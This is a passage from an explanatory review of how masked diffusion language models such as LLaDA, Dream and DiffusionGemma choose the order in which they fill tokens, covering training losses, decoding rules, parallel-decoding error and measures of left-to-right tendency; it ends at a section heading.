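# Token generation order in masked diffusion language models compared with left-to-right generation

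## How masked diffusion models fill in text and choose an order

A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in blanks. It starts from a prompt followed by a row of mask symbols, predicts a token (a word or a piece of a word) for every mask, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no mask remains. It doesn't have to work from the beginning of the text to the end. Most of today's large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and predict each token from the tokens before it.

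Diffusion first became popular for images, where a training program adds noise to a picture and a network learns to remove it. Words have no slightly noisy version, so for text researchers usually replace whole tokens with a mask. The idea is several years old, but it reached the size of ordinary large language models only when Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model called LLaDA from scratch. Developers of such models often cite the ability to fill in tokens in any order as an advantage, for instance in planning or in reasoning backwards from an answer. Whether this ability helps depends first on which order a model follows in practice. The decoding rule, a small procedure outside the neural network, determines that order.

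### The left-to-right factorisation

An autoregressive model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying one conditional probability per token. For a text of L tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

The equation is the chain rule of probability, which is exact, but the network only estimates each factor. To generate text, a program runs the network to get a distribution over the next token, samples a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At temperature one, the program uses the network's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten them, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token.

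A causal mask in the network (unrelated to the mask symbols above) keeps each position from using information about later ones. The intermediate results for earlier positions therefore stay valid as the text grows, so the program can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

### Training on randomly masked text

A masked diffusion model learns from damaged text. One training step of LLaDA runs as follows:

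1. Take a passage from the training data and draw a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token by the mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others.
3. Run the network once on the damaged passage, which yields a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position.
4. Add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the true tokens at the masked positions, divide by t, and adjust the network to make the result smaller.

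Written out, the loss is

Loss = −E { (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x_t) }

where the sum runs over the masked positions i, x_t is the damaged passage, and E stands for the average over passages, masking rates and patterns of masks. Unmasked positions contribute nothing.

The factor 1/t compensates for the number of masks. In a passage of ten tokens, a masking rate of 0.3 leaves three masks on average and a rate of 0.8 leaves eight. Dividing by the rate gives both cases the same total weight of ten, so each masked token counts for more when most of the passage is visible. With this weighting, as Nie and colleagues explain, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which autoregressive training minimises directly. The weighting therefore makes the network a proper generative model rather than only a tool for filling in blanks. Earlier masked language models such as BERT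 used a fixed masking rate, so they were rarely trained on the nearly empty passages from which generation has to start.

The weights can also vary from token to token. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, argue that a single masking rate for a whole passage doesn't reflect how hard each token is to fill, because a mask beside several visible words is easier to fill than one deep inside a gap. When training their model, Dream, they weight each masked token by summing contributions from the visible tokens, with nearby tokens contributing most.

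LLaDA has no causal mask, so the prediction at a masked position draws on all visible tokens on both sides. The network does not need the masking probability t as an input, because the right prediction depends only on which tokens are visible and what they are. Over many training steps, it is trained to predict tokens from every kind of partial context, which makes the objective equivalent to training an autoregressive model on all possible orders at once. Bidirectional attention also makes generation slower. Each newly filled token can change the activations at every other position, so LLaDA in its original form cannot use a key-value cache.

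For instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Nie and colleagues kept the same loss but masked tokens only in the response.

### Generating from a row of masks

To answer a prompt, the program appends a fixed number of masks, say 256, and chooses a number of steps. In each step, the network predicts the tokens at all masked positions at once. The program then commits some of these predictions, fixing those tokens as context for later steps, and leaves the other positions masked. In standard masked diffusion, a committed token never changes. The order in which positions receive their tokens is called the unmasking order, and it can differ from their order in the text.

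The masking schedule determines how many tokens the model fills in at each step, on average. When the masking rate falls from t to a lower value s, each masked position stays masked with probability s/t. For example, with eight masked positions and four steps, the rate could fall from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. In the first step, each position has a one in four chance of being filled, so two of the eight are filled on average. If two are, each of the remaining six has a one in three chance in the second step, so two more are filled on average.

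The user sets the length of the row in advance. If the answer is shorter than the row, LLaDA fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the program then removes. The choice of length seems to matter little. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the instruction-tuned LLaDA solved between 73.8 and 75.3 per cent of the problems with rows of 256, 512 and 1,024 masks.

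When there are fewer steps than masks, the program must commit several tokens in some steps, which is called parallel decoding. This is the main source of speed in these models, but it can also cause errors because the program draws the tokens in each step independently. Suppose a phrase could equally well become "salt and pepper" or "bread and butter". A program that fills both nouns in the same step can produce "salt and butter". Filling them one at a time, in either order, avoids the clash. Experiments on order have to separate this effect from the effect of order itself, so Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, compare decoding rules at one token per step.

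### Rules for choosing the next position

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) separates each generation step into position selection and token prediction. The network predicts a distribution over tokens at every masked position, and the decoding rule selects which positions to fill. The same trained network can produce different probability distributions over finished texts under different rules, so a description of LLaDA's generation order needs to specify the rule.

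The common rules, for one token per step unless the rule sets its own number, are these:

- Random order: draw one of the masked positions at random, all with equal chance, and sample a token there.
- Left-to-right decoding: go to the leftmost mask and sample a token there. The network stays bidirectional, and the masks further right remain part of its input.
- Top-probability position selection: note the probability of the likeliest token at each mask, go to the position where that number is highest, and sample a token there.
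- Top-two margin: at each mask, subtract the probability of the second-likeliest token from that of the likeliest. Go to the position with the largest difference and sample.
- Lowest entropy: at each mask, compute the entropy −Σ p log p, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the entire vocabulary. Go to the position with the smallest value and sample.
- Confidence threshold: commit a token at every mask where the likeliest token reaches a set probability, however many there are. If none does, commit only at the position with the highest.

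The training loss assumes random order, but Turok and colleagues point out that the leading open models choose positions by a deterministic rule because random order gives worse text. The last four rules in the list, grouped in the literature as confidence-based decoding, all first fill the positions where the prediction looks most certain. They measure certainty differently, though, and can pick completely different positions.

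Consider four masks, A to D from left to right, with these predictions:

| Position | Token probabilities | Top probability | Top-two margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.55, then nine tokens at 0.05 | 0.55 | **0.50** | 1.68 |
| D | 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | **0.74** |

Left-to-right decoding fills A first, even though its top token is less probable than those at the other three positions. Top-probability selection picks B. The margin rule picks C, where one token is far more likely than any other. C ranks last by entropy, however, because the rest of its probability is spread over many unlikely tokens. The entropy rule picks D, where nearly all the probability is on two tokens, but these are almost equally likely, so D ranks last by margin.

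At a confidence threshold of 0.52, the model would commit tokens at B and C in the same step. No position would meet a threshold of 0.95, so the model would fall back to filling B alone. Whichever position is filled first, the network then runs again with the new token in place, and all the values for the remaining positions can change. The table can therefore be used to choose only the first step, since a token at B may make A nearly certain or make one of the closely matched candidates at D the clear choice.

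### Two procedures under one name

The label "confidence-based decoding" also covers a rule that reverses the two decisions. Low-confidence remasking, which Nie and colleagues adopted for LLaDA from earlier work on images, samples first and selects afterwards. Jeon and colleagues set it beside top-probability position selection, one token per step:

| | Low-confidence remasking | Top-probability position selection |
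|---|---|---|
| First | Sample a token at every masked position | Find the likeliest token's probability at every masked position |
| Then | Find the sampled token with the highest probability | Pick the position where that probability is highest |
| Finally | Commit that token and discard the other samples | Sample a token at that position and commit it |

"Remasking" here means discarding newly sampled tokens. The rule does not reopen positions that already hold a committed token, although other methods do.

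At temperature zero, the two rules give the same result. Every sample is then the most likely token at its position, so both rules commit the most likely token at B. Nie and colleagues' pseudocode for LLaDA uses this greedy choice, so the difference between the rules does not appear there. According to Jeon and colleagues, earlier papers have sometimes described one rule and run experiments with the other.

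Top-probability selection and low-confidence remasking behave differently above temperature zero. At temperature one, top-probability selection always chooses position B in the four-mask example, where it commits the favourite 60 per cent of the time and the runner-up 35 per cent. Low-confidence remasking draws a token at all four positions and commits the one with the highest probability. It also commits B's favourite 60 per cent of the time, whenever that token is drawn. In nearly all other cases, the most probable token drawn is at C or D, and the rule commits that one. It commits B's runner-up, which has a probability of 0.35, only if the other draws are one of A's 0.3 tokens, one of C's 0.05 tokens and D's 0.01 token. The chance of all this is 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. Low-confidence remasking therefore filters out unlikely tokens as well as choosing an order,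 which affects how much repeated samples vary. An experiment that replaces it with left-to-right decoding at a positive temperature changes both the order and the filtering.

### Block decoding

Many systems add a coarser constraint to these rules. Block decoding splits the answer into blocks of fixed length and fills them from left to right, with free order only inside the current block. If the four masks above formed two blocks of two, C and D could not be filled until both A and B were full, and the top-probability, margin and entropy rules would all begin with B. The order is strictly left to right when each block is one token long, and free when a single block covers the whole answer.

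The instruction-tuned LLaDA first used blocks to fix a problem with end-of-text tokens. Its tuning data padded short responses with these tokens, so the model learned to predict them confidently. Low-confidence remasking keeps the most confident predictions, and without blocks it produced far too many end-of-text tokens. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues measured 12.9 per cent accuracy for low-confidence remasking without blocks and 73.8 per cent with blocks of 32 tokens. The lack of blocks alone does not explain the low score, since the same model reached 72.0 per cent with random order and no blocks. The base model, whose training included no such padding, scored almost the same without blocks (64.7 per cent) as with them (64.4 per cent).

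In LLaDA's published results, the model's freedom to choose a generation order varies by benchmark. The settings were 256 tokens in blocks of 8 for GSM8K, 512 tokens in blocks of 32 for the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and 256 tokens in a single block for the competition problems in MATH. LLaDA's GSM8K score therefore comes from a nearly left-to-right procedure, unlike its MATH score.

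Finished blocks no longer change, so a network designed for the purpose can cache them much as an autoregressive model caches earlier tokens. The program can also keep adding blocks until the answer ends, so the length doesn't have to be fixed beforehand.

### The systems in use in late 2026

LLaDA and Dream remain the models with the freest generation order. Dream, which has seven billion parameters, can fill masks in any order. Ye and colleagues built it by training the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 7B on a further 580 billion tokens with the masked objective. To preserve what Qwen had learned, they kept its method of using the network's internal state at one position to predict the token at the next. Any left-to-right tendency in Dream could therefore be left over from Qwen, which complicates findings about its generation order. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so it does not have this confound.

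*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces iLLaDA, LLaDA's direct successor, which was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for the original. It keeps the masked objective and bidirectional attention but generates text in blocks. The program appends a block of masks, fills it by low-confidence remasking, and adds another block unless a stop token has appeared. The base model averages 63.9 across eight benchmarks, slightly above the 63.3 of Qwen2.5 7B. The instruction-tuned version trails its Qwen counterpart by ten points. Its developers attribute this gap largely to reinforcement learning, which Qwen received and iLLaDA did not.

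In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted two autoregressive models into diffusion models of 16 and 100 billion parameters. They treated an autoregressive model as a block decoder with a block length of one, raised the length in stages to 4,096, so that each training sequence was a single block, and then reduced it to about 32 for efficiency. In their evaluations, the models fill blocks of 32 tokens at temperature zero. Each step commits every token whose probability exceeds 0.95, or a fixed number of the most probable tokens if too few qualify. The models can therefore fill in tokens in any order only within a block of about two dozen words, and a single step may fill much of that block.

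DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion language model from Google DeepMind, uses random tokens from its vocabulary as noise instead of masks (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, which the developers call canvases, and each canvas starts as random tokens. The developers built it by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and the same weights can still generate text from left to right, one token at a time. In diffusion mode, each step draws a token at every position and ranks the positions by entropy. The program accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until their total entropy passes a budget, 0.1 by default, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. A canvas takes about 12 steps on average.

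The program ranks the positions from scratch at each step, so acceptance is provisional. A position that drops out of the low-entropy group loses its token, which *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) describes as a revoked acceptance. Tokens are final only once their canvas is complete, and the program completes canvases from left to right. The step at which a token was committed is therefore clear in LLaDA but not in DiffusionGemma, where a position may gain, lose and regain a token before the canvas is complete. Measures of unmasking order need some adjustment before they can be applied to DiffusionGemma.

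The commercial systems are closed, and their developers do not disclose the order in which they generate text. Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Its announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, gives a speed of 1,068 tokens per second and a size more than forty times that of the first Mercury, but no type of noise or decoding rule. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes Mercury 3's predecessor as refining several blocks of text simultaneously, like an editor revising a whole draft. Almost any of the rules above could fit that description. Google's Gemini Diffusion is also available only as a proprietary service, so research on generation order relies on the open models.

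## What probability theory says about order

By the chain rule of probability, the decoding rule would not affect what an ideal model writes if the program samples one token at a time. Real systems depart from this ideal in several ways, and each departure makes order matter in a different way.

### Why order does not matter to an ideal model

The chain rule works in any order, not only from left to right. For a text of three tokens:

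p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = p(x₃) · p(x₁ | x₃) · p(x₂ | x₁, x₃)

Both products equal the joint probability p(x₁, x₂, x₃). Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* Two masks stand for a city, which is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with probability one half each. If a program fills the left mask first, it draws "New" half the time, and "York" is then certain. If it fills the right mask first, it draws "York" half the time, and "New" is then certain. Either order produces each city with probability one half.

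Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, use the same argument to show that a masked diffusion model with perfect predictions samples from the data distribution whatever order it generates tokens in. The order can even depend on the tokens committed so far, as in top-probability position selection. Because such a rule depends only on committed tokens, each finished text can be generated in only one order. The text's probability is the product of the conditionals along that order, which equals p(x) by the chain rule.

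Low-confidence remasking doesn't have this property, because it also filters out unlikely tokens. Suppose two positions are independent, and each should be "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. "No no" should then appear 1 per cent of the time. The rule draws a token for each position and commits a "yes" if there is one, so it commits a "no" first only when both draws are "no", which happens 1 per cent of the time. It then redraws the other position, which is "no" 10 per cent of the time. "No no" therefore appears only 0.1 per cent of the time, even though every prediction is exact.

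### Inexact and inconsistent predictions

A trained network estimates each conditional probability separately, and the estimates need not be consistent with one another. In the city example, when both positions are masked, a network might give "New" a probability of 0.6 in the first position and "York" a probability of 0.5 in the second. It might also give each word a probability of 1 once the other is filled in. It would then write "New York" 60 per cent of the time from left to right but 50 per cent from right to left, so no single joint distribution has all of these conditionals.

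Asadov and colleagues measured this inconsistency in two versions of Dream-Coder, a relative of Dream trained for programming. For a fixed block of four tokens, they multiplied the conditionals along different orders. The block's log-probability varied by 0.18 to 0.59 bits, or a factor of about 1.1 to 1.5 in probability. An easy mistake is to ignore Dream's inherited next-token convention and read the output one position off, which inflated the apparent inconsistency 14 to 41 times.

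Inconsistency means that orders differ, but not which order is better. For that, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, compare the generated distribution with the true one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For one token per step in order σ, they show that

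D(p_model,σ ‖ p_data) = Σ_t E[ D( p_model(· | context at step t) ‖ p_data(· | same context) ) ]

where E averages over contexts that the model itself has generated. The order affects this sum in two ways. It determines which prediction problems the network has to solve, and an early mistake changes the context for every later prediction.

Confidence-based decoding predicts the easiest tokens first. Zhang and colleagues justify this order by assuming that the expected error at a step is at most a constant α times the entropy of the prediction, plus λ times the error in the context, plus a fixed remainder. Under this assumption, the total error has an upper bound in which the entropy at step t of T is multiplied by α(1 + λ)^(T−t). With ten tokens and λ = 0.1, entropy at the first step has about 2.4 times the weight of entropy at the last. The case for generating uncertain tokens last is stronger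 when λ is larger, meaning the model is more sensitive to errors in its context.

This result does not prove that easy-first order is best. By the chain rule for entropy, the entropies of an exact distribution add up to the same total in any order, so the bound differs between orders only because of the weights, and would be the same for every order if λ were zero. The rule also picks the lowest entropy at the current step, which may not give the lowest weighted sum over the whole text. The assumption fails wherever a network is confidently wrong.

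### Choosing the likeliest token

The chain rule describes sampling. At temperature zero the program always takes the likeliest token, and then order can change the output even when every conditional is exact. Suppose two masks stand for the name of an American state, with these joint probabilities:

| | Carolina | Dakota | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| South | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
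| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | |

Left-to-right decoding takes "North", the more likely first word, and then "Dakota". Top-probability selection starts with the second word, because its top probability of 0.65 is greater than the first word's 0.60. It takes "Carolina" and then "South", and "South Carolina" is the most likely name overall. With other probabilities, left-to-right decoding could find the most likely text instead. Many benchmark evaluations, including those of LLaDA2.0, run at temperature zero, so a difference between orders in such a test doesn't by itself show that the network's predictions are wrong.

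### What training on every order costs

Masked diffusion training amounts to any-order autoregression, which means training an autoregressive model on all L! orders of a text of L tokens, with equal weight. In a three-token text, for example, predicting the third token from the first alone occurs in one of the six possible orders (first, third, second), so it has a weight of one sixth. In masked training with rate t, the first token is visible and the other two are masked with probability (1 − t)t². Dividing this by t gives (1 − t)t, which also averages to one sixth over all rates between 0 and 1. The weights match for every other prediction problem too.

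According to Turok and colleagues, this loss equals the negative log-likelihood under random-order generation only if the network gives the text the same probability in every order. Otherwise the loss is an upper bound, so part of the apparent weakness of masked diffusion models on this measure comes from disagreement between orders.

Any-order training also requires the network to learn many more prediction problems. For a text of ten tokens, a left-to-right model learns ten problems, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model may have to predict each token from any subset of the other nine, which makes 5,120 problems. Kim and colleagues argue that some of these extra problems are computationally intractable.

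The argument uses constructed texts in which some tokens are random and the rest are functions of them. In one example, the text lists a random colour for each of many points, then records whether the colours differ for certain pairs of points. This is easy to learn from left to right, because the colours are independent and each later token depends on two visible colours. But random masking can hide all the colours and leave some of the records visible, so the network has to find colours that fit the records, which is a version of the graph-colouring problem. The colours are impossible to recover if too few records are visible, while an efficient algorithm can make progress if there are enough. In between, the records contain information that no efficient algorithm is expected to extract. For five colours, this range runs from about 13 to 16 visible "different" records per point.

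Kim and colleagues prove a general version for certain ranges of the masking rate. Within those ranges, the probability that a random mask produces an intractable problem doesn't shrink as the text grows. The proof depends on a conjecture from statistical physics about when such problems become hard, and it concerns texts designed to have an easy direction and a hard one. Ordinary sentences don't divide so cleanly, so the size of the effect in natural language has to be measured.

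Kim and colleagues trained autoregressive models on text whose positions they had shuffled by a fixed permutation. Models trained on fully random permutations predicted text less well than left-to-right models with the same computing budget, and permutations closer to the normal order gave results in between. A masked diffusion model showed the same pattern when they scored it along different orders, though the differences were modest. Its validation loss was 3.171 from left to right, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in random order. The masked model did not do much worse than models trained on a single random permutation, even though it had to learn exponentially more prediction problems. Kim and colleagues attribute this to useful transfer between problems.

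Any-order training makes learning harder, but it also lets the decoding rule avoid the problems that the network has learned badly. In constructed data with 25 random tokens and 275 tokens that depended on them, random-order decoding got 78 per cent of the dependent tokens right, compared with 75 per cent for guessing. Choosing positions by the network's certainty raised this to 94 per cent with no further training, and Kim and colleagues found an even larger gain on Sudoku.

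Comparisons between LLaDA-style and left-to-right models usually confound training order with architecture, because LLaDA-style models use bidirectional attention and left-to-right models use a causal mask. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training a left-to-right model and an any-order model on the same web text with the same causal architecture, the size of GPT-2 Small. The any-order model also received the position of the token it had to predict. Its loss fell much more slowly than the left-to-right model's early in training.

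Any-order training might be slower because one set of weights has to handle so many orders, or because most orders suit language poorly. To separate these explanations, Xue and colleagues trained models on a single random permutation that never changed. These models had only one order to learn but still learned much more slowly than the left-to-right model. Shuffling tokens only within short blocks, which the model processed from left to right, gave an intermediate speed. The orders themselves therefore account for part of the slowdown. Xue and colleagues point out that the lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every order, so the differences reflect how hard the conditionals are to learn.

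The penalty also shrank when 10 per cent of the training examples used left-to-right order and the rest used random orders. The model became much better at left-to-right prediction, and it even improved on random orders, although it saw fewer of them. Weighting all permutations equally is therefore not the best way to train even an any-order model. The size of the penalty may not carry over to LLaDA, because these models were small and causal. A causal model's prediction can depend on the order in which it received its context, whereas LLaDA's depends only on which tokens are visible and where they are.

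### The cost of committing several tokens at once

With parallel decoding, even a perfect network generates the wrong distribution. Let c be the visible context and S the set of positions that the program fills in one step. The tokens should come from the joint distribution p(x_S | c), but the program draws each from its own distribution p(xᵢ | c). The KL divergence between the two is

D = Σ p(x_S | c) · log [ p(x_S | c) / Π p(xᵢ | c) ]

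The logarithm splits into a term for the joint distribution and one for each token. Averaging them gives entropies:

D = Σᵢ H(xᵢ | c) − H(x_S | c) = C(S | c)

The quantity C is the conditional total correlation, which measures how much the tokens in S depend on one another given the context. It is zero when they are independent or when S contains a single token.

In the city example, each word on its own has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because there are only two cities. The total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Sampling both words independently gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half of the results are "New Angeles" or "Los York".

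Better training cannot remove this loss. Any errors in the network's individual predictions add to C, so *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes C as a floor on the error of parallel decoding. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) gives the total loss for a whole text when the schedule fixes the groups of positions in advance. If the individual predictions are exact, this total is the sum over steps of the expected conditional total correlation. A lemma in *ParallelBench* (2025) shows that splitting one step into two never increases the sum. Any saving comes from the second group of tokens, because the program can now use the first group to predict it.

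Order matters here because it determines which tokens are filled in the same step. Suppose a text names two independently chosen cities, each with a two-word name, and the program has two steps to fill the four words. If it fills one city per step, as left-to-right decoding at two tokens per step does, it loses 1 bit each time and gets at least one city wrong three times in four. If it fills both first words and then both second words, it loses nothing, because the words within each step are independent. More generally, neighbouring words often depend on one another, so filling adjacent tokens in the same step is risky.

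The average loss in bits, or forward divergence, can understate the errors that parallel sampling introduces. Zhang and colleagues compare it with the reverse divergence, which scores the generated texts under the true distribution. In the city example, the forward divergence is 1 bit, but the reverse divergence is infinite because "New Angeles" has a true probability of zero. The reverse divergence can also be very large while the forward divergence is small, if parallel sampling occasionally produces text that should almost never occur.

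Common decoding rules cannot detect these dependencies directly because they use each position's distribution on its own. Two fair coins have the same individual distributions whether they are independent or always agree. To test how much this limits the rules in practice, Asadov and colleagues filled four neighbouring masks one at a time in LLaDA and Dream-Coder, in 64 random orders per block, and used the entropies to estimate C for filling all four at once. For the base version of LLaDA, the estimate averaged 5.5 bits when everything to the right was masked too, and 1.8 bits when there was text on both sides.

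The separate distributions were fairly informative about C. They set an upper limit on it, equal to the sum of the entropies minus the largest one, and in most of the models, C for a typical block was about half that limit. In three of the four models, the best prediction of C from them was off by 0.7 to 1.2 bits. Average confidence over a block tracked C better than the confidence of its least certain position, which is what a confidence threshold checks. Asadov and colleagues did not test whether a decoder using the average would produce better text.

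### Comparing orders by exact likelihood

Order can change the probability that a model gives to a text, so a fair comparison of decoding rules needs that probability under each rule. For random order, it would require a sum over all L! orders. The DUEL method of Turok and colleagues avoids the sum for deterministic rules. The program takes an existing text and replays the generation process on it:

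1. Start with every position masked and run the network.
2. Let the decoding rule choose the next position or positions.
3. Add the log-probability that the network gives to the true token at each chosen position.
4. Reveal the true tokens there, run the network again and repeat until no mask remains.

A deterministic rule can produce a given text in only one order, and the replay follows that order, so the total is the exact log-likelihood. The method also works when a step fills several tokens, because it scores the independent draws that the program would make. It doesn't cover rules that reopen committed positions or rules that choose positions partly by chance, such as low-confidence remasking above temperature zero.

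Turok and colleagues applied the method to BD3-LM, a block diffusion model with 110 million parameters and blocks of 16 tokens. They measured perplexity on 1,000 sequences of unseen web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

| Tokens per step | Left-to-right | Top probability | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **21.46** | 22.04 | 22.35 |
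| 2 | 44.51 | 34.74 | **32.33** |
| 4 | 109.00 | 67.15 | **57.66** |
| 8 | 240.27 | 165.48 | **141.31** |

At one token per step, the three rules perform similarly, with left-to-right decoding slightly ahead. Left-to-right decoding also does better in LLaDA, with a perplexity of 12.37 against 12.77 for the margin rule. With several tokens per step, it becomes the worst of the three, as one would expect if neighbouring tokens depend on one another. The number of tokens per step has a much larger effect than the rule. Even the best rule loses a great deal of accuracy when it decodes two tokens per step instead of one.

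Turok and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, blindly compare about 500 pairs of generated texts for each pair of rules, and the results agreed with these figures. The judge showed no clear preference at one token per step. At two tokens per step, it preferred the margin rule to left-to-right decoding in 92 per cent of comparisons for BD3-LM and 84 per cent for LLaDA.

Exact scoring also narrows the gap with autoregressive models, though most of it remains. On web text, an autoregressive model reached a perplexity of 17.54. A masked diffusion model of the same size, trained the same way, had an upper bound of 22.98 under random order and an exact value of 21.86 when it chose positions by top probability within blocks of four.

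In the March 2026 version of their paper, Turok and colleagues also tried all 24 orders within each block of four tokens and kept the one that gave the true text the highest probability. On news articles, this lowered perplexity from 54.94 for left-to-right decoding to 36.47, compared with 52.11 for an autoregressive model. They present the result as evidence of unused potential. But 36.47 is not the perplexity of any model that could generate text, because choosing the order this way requires knowing the text in advance, and if every possible text were scored by its best order, the probabilities could add up to more than one. The result does show how strongly the trained network's predictions depend on order, since consistent conditionals would have given the text the same probability under all 24 orders.

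### A proof of efficiency and its assumptions

If a network's predictions for many tokens are nearly certain, filling them in together should reduce accuracy very little. Cai and Li (2026) formalize and prove this in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*. Their rule goes through the masked positions in random order, committing a token at each and adding up the entropies of the predictions. When the sum passes a threshold, the step ends and the network runs again. A step therefore commits more tokens when the predictions are more certain.

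Cai and Li assume that every individual prediction is exact, so parallel sampling is the only source of error. For a text of L tokens whose distribution has entropy H, they show that the rule can keep the expected KL divergence below any chosen ε. The expected number of steps is then at most

4 · (H/ε + 1) · (log₂ L + 1) + 1

Predictable text thus needs fewer steps, and the rule adapts without requiring H in advance. But the guarantee is loose. For 1,024 tokens, the bound falls below one step per token only if the permitted error ε exceeds about 1/22 of the entropy. The rule may do much better in practice. A variant that ends a step at the first token with high entropy has a weaker guarantee and requires an estimate of H.

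The proof depends on the random order. Practical rules usually sort positions by certainty, and Cai and Li prove that under sorted order, some low-entropy distributions produce an error as large as a constant fraction of their entropy. This could happen in a text made of many independent two-word names like the city above, but with different odds for each name. The two words of a name always have the same entropy, so sorting puts them next to each other and the program tends to commit them in the same step. A random order usually separates them. The theorem therefore supports using confidence to decide how many tokens to commit, but not which ones to commit first.

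### Questions for experiment

Theory does not determine the sign or size of most order effects. The error formula of Zhang and colleagues requires the true conditional probabilities, which nobody knows for natural language. With confidence-based rules, the order also depends on the trained network, so it is impossible to predict from a theorem whether LLaDA will begin with the answer to a question, with punctuation or with the first word.

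A better likelihood also does not guarantee more correct answers. Likelihood depends on every token of a particular text, while a mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final result, which a model can reach through many wordings. Two ordering rules with nearly equal perplexity could differ in accuracy if one commits a decisive number too early. Testing this requires recording the order in which trained models commit their tokens, then changing that order while keeping the network, the temperature and the number of tokens per step the same.

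## The orders trained models follow, as measured

Anyone running an open masked diffusion model can easily record its unmasking order by logging the step at which it commits each token. Most published records show a clear left-to-right tendency, but the order is rarely strict. The strength of this tendency varies with the task, the decoding rule and the handling of end-of-text tokens. Some of the reported variation comes from the measures used.

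### Measures of order and parallelism

Kendall's tau compares every pair of positions in a text. A pair is concordant if the program committed the left token at an earlier step than the right one, and discordant if it committed the right one first. For a text of n tokens with C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator of Kendall's τ is the total number of pairs. Generating one token at a time gives 1 in strict left-to-right order and −1 in strict right-to-left order, while random orders average 0. Some researchers instead report the Kendall distance, which is the share of discordant pairs. When every token has its own step, a distance of d corresponds to τ = 1 − 2d.

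*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two other measures, local and global AR-ness (short for autoregressive-ness). Local AR-ness@k is the share of steps at which the new token and the k tokens committed just before it form an unbroken run from left to right. Global AR-ness@k is the share of steps at which the program fills one of the k leftmost remaining masks. Two invented orders show how much the measures can differ. Their local counts leave out the first step, which has no predecessor.

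| Positions in the order of filling | Kendall's tau | Local AR-ness@1 | Global AR-ness@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, …, 100, 1 | 0.96 | 98 of 99 | 1 of 100 |

In the second row, the program skips the first position, fills the other 99 from left to right and then returns to the first. Tau and local AR-ness are both close to their values for a perfect left-to-right order. Global AR-ness@1 is close to zero because the first position stays masked until the last step, but it rises to 1 at k = 2.

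Zhong and colleagues also measure speed, using average finalization parallelism (AFP), the number of tokens divided by the number of steps in which the program committed at least one token. An autoregressive model has an AFP of 1, and a program that fills four masks in two steps has an AFP of 2. Unlike tokens per second, AFP doesn't depend on the hardware.

### How ties lower Kendall's tau

Parallel decoding generates some pairs of tokens in the same step. Zhong and colleagues' formula counts these ties as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps them in the denominator. Suppose a program fills four positions in two steps, first the left two and then the right two. Of the six pairs, four are concordant and two are ties, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67, even though no token was generated before one to its left.

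If a program fills n positions strictly from left to right in equal groups of m, tau is (n − m)/(n − 1). For a block of 32 tokens, tau falls from 1 at one token per step to 0.90 at four, 0.77 at eight, and 0 when all 32 are filled in one step. At a given AFP, groups of unequal size create more ties, so these values are the highest tau can reach.

Zhong and colleagues object to AR-ness because it mixes order with parallelism, but their version of tau has the same problem. A high tau is still informative, since ties can only pull the value towards zero. If tau exceeds 0.8, fewer than one pair in ten can be discordant. A low tau could mean that the program filled positions out of order, or only that it filled many at once. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma divides by C + D instead, which avoids this ambiguity. It equals 1 in the four-token example.

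### Models that can fill any position

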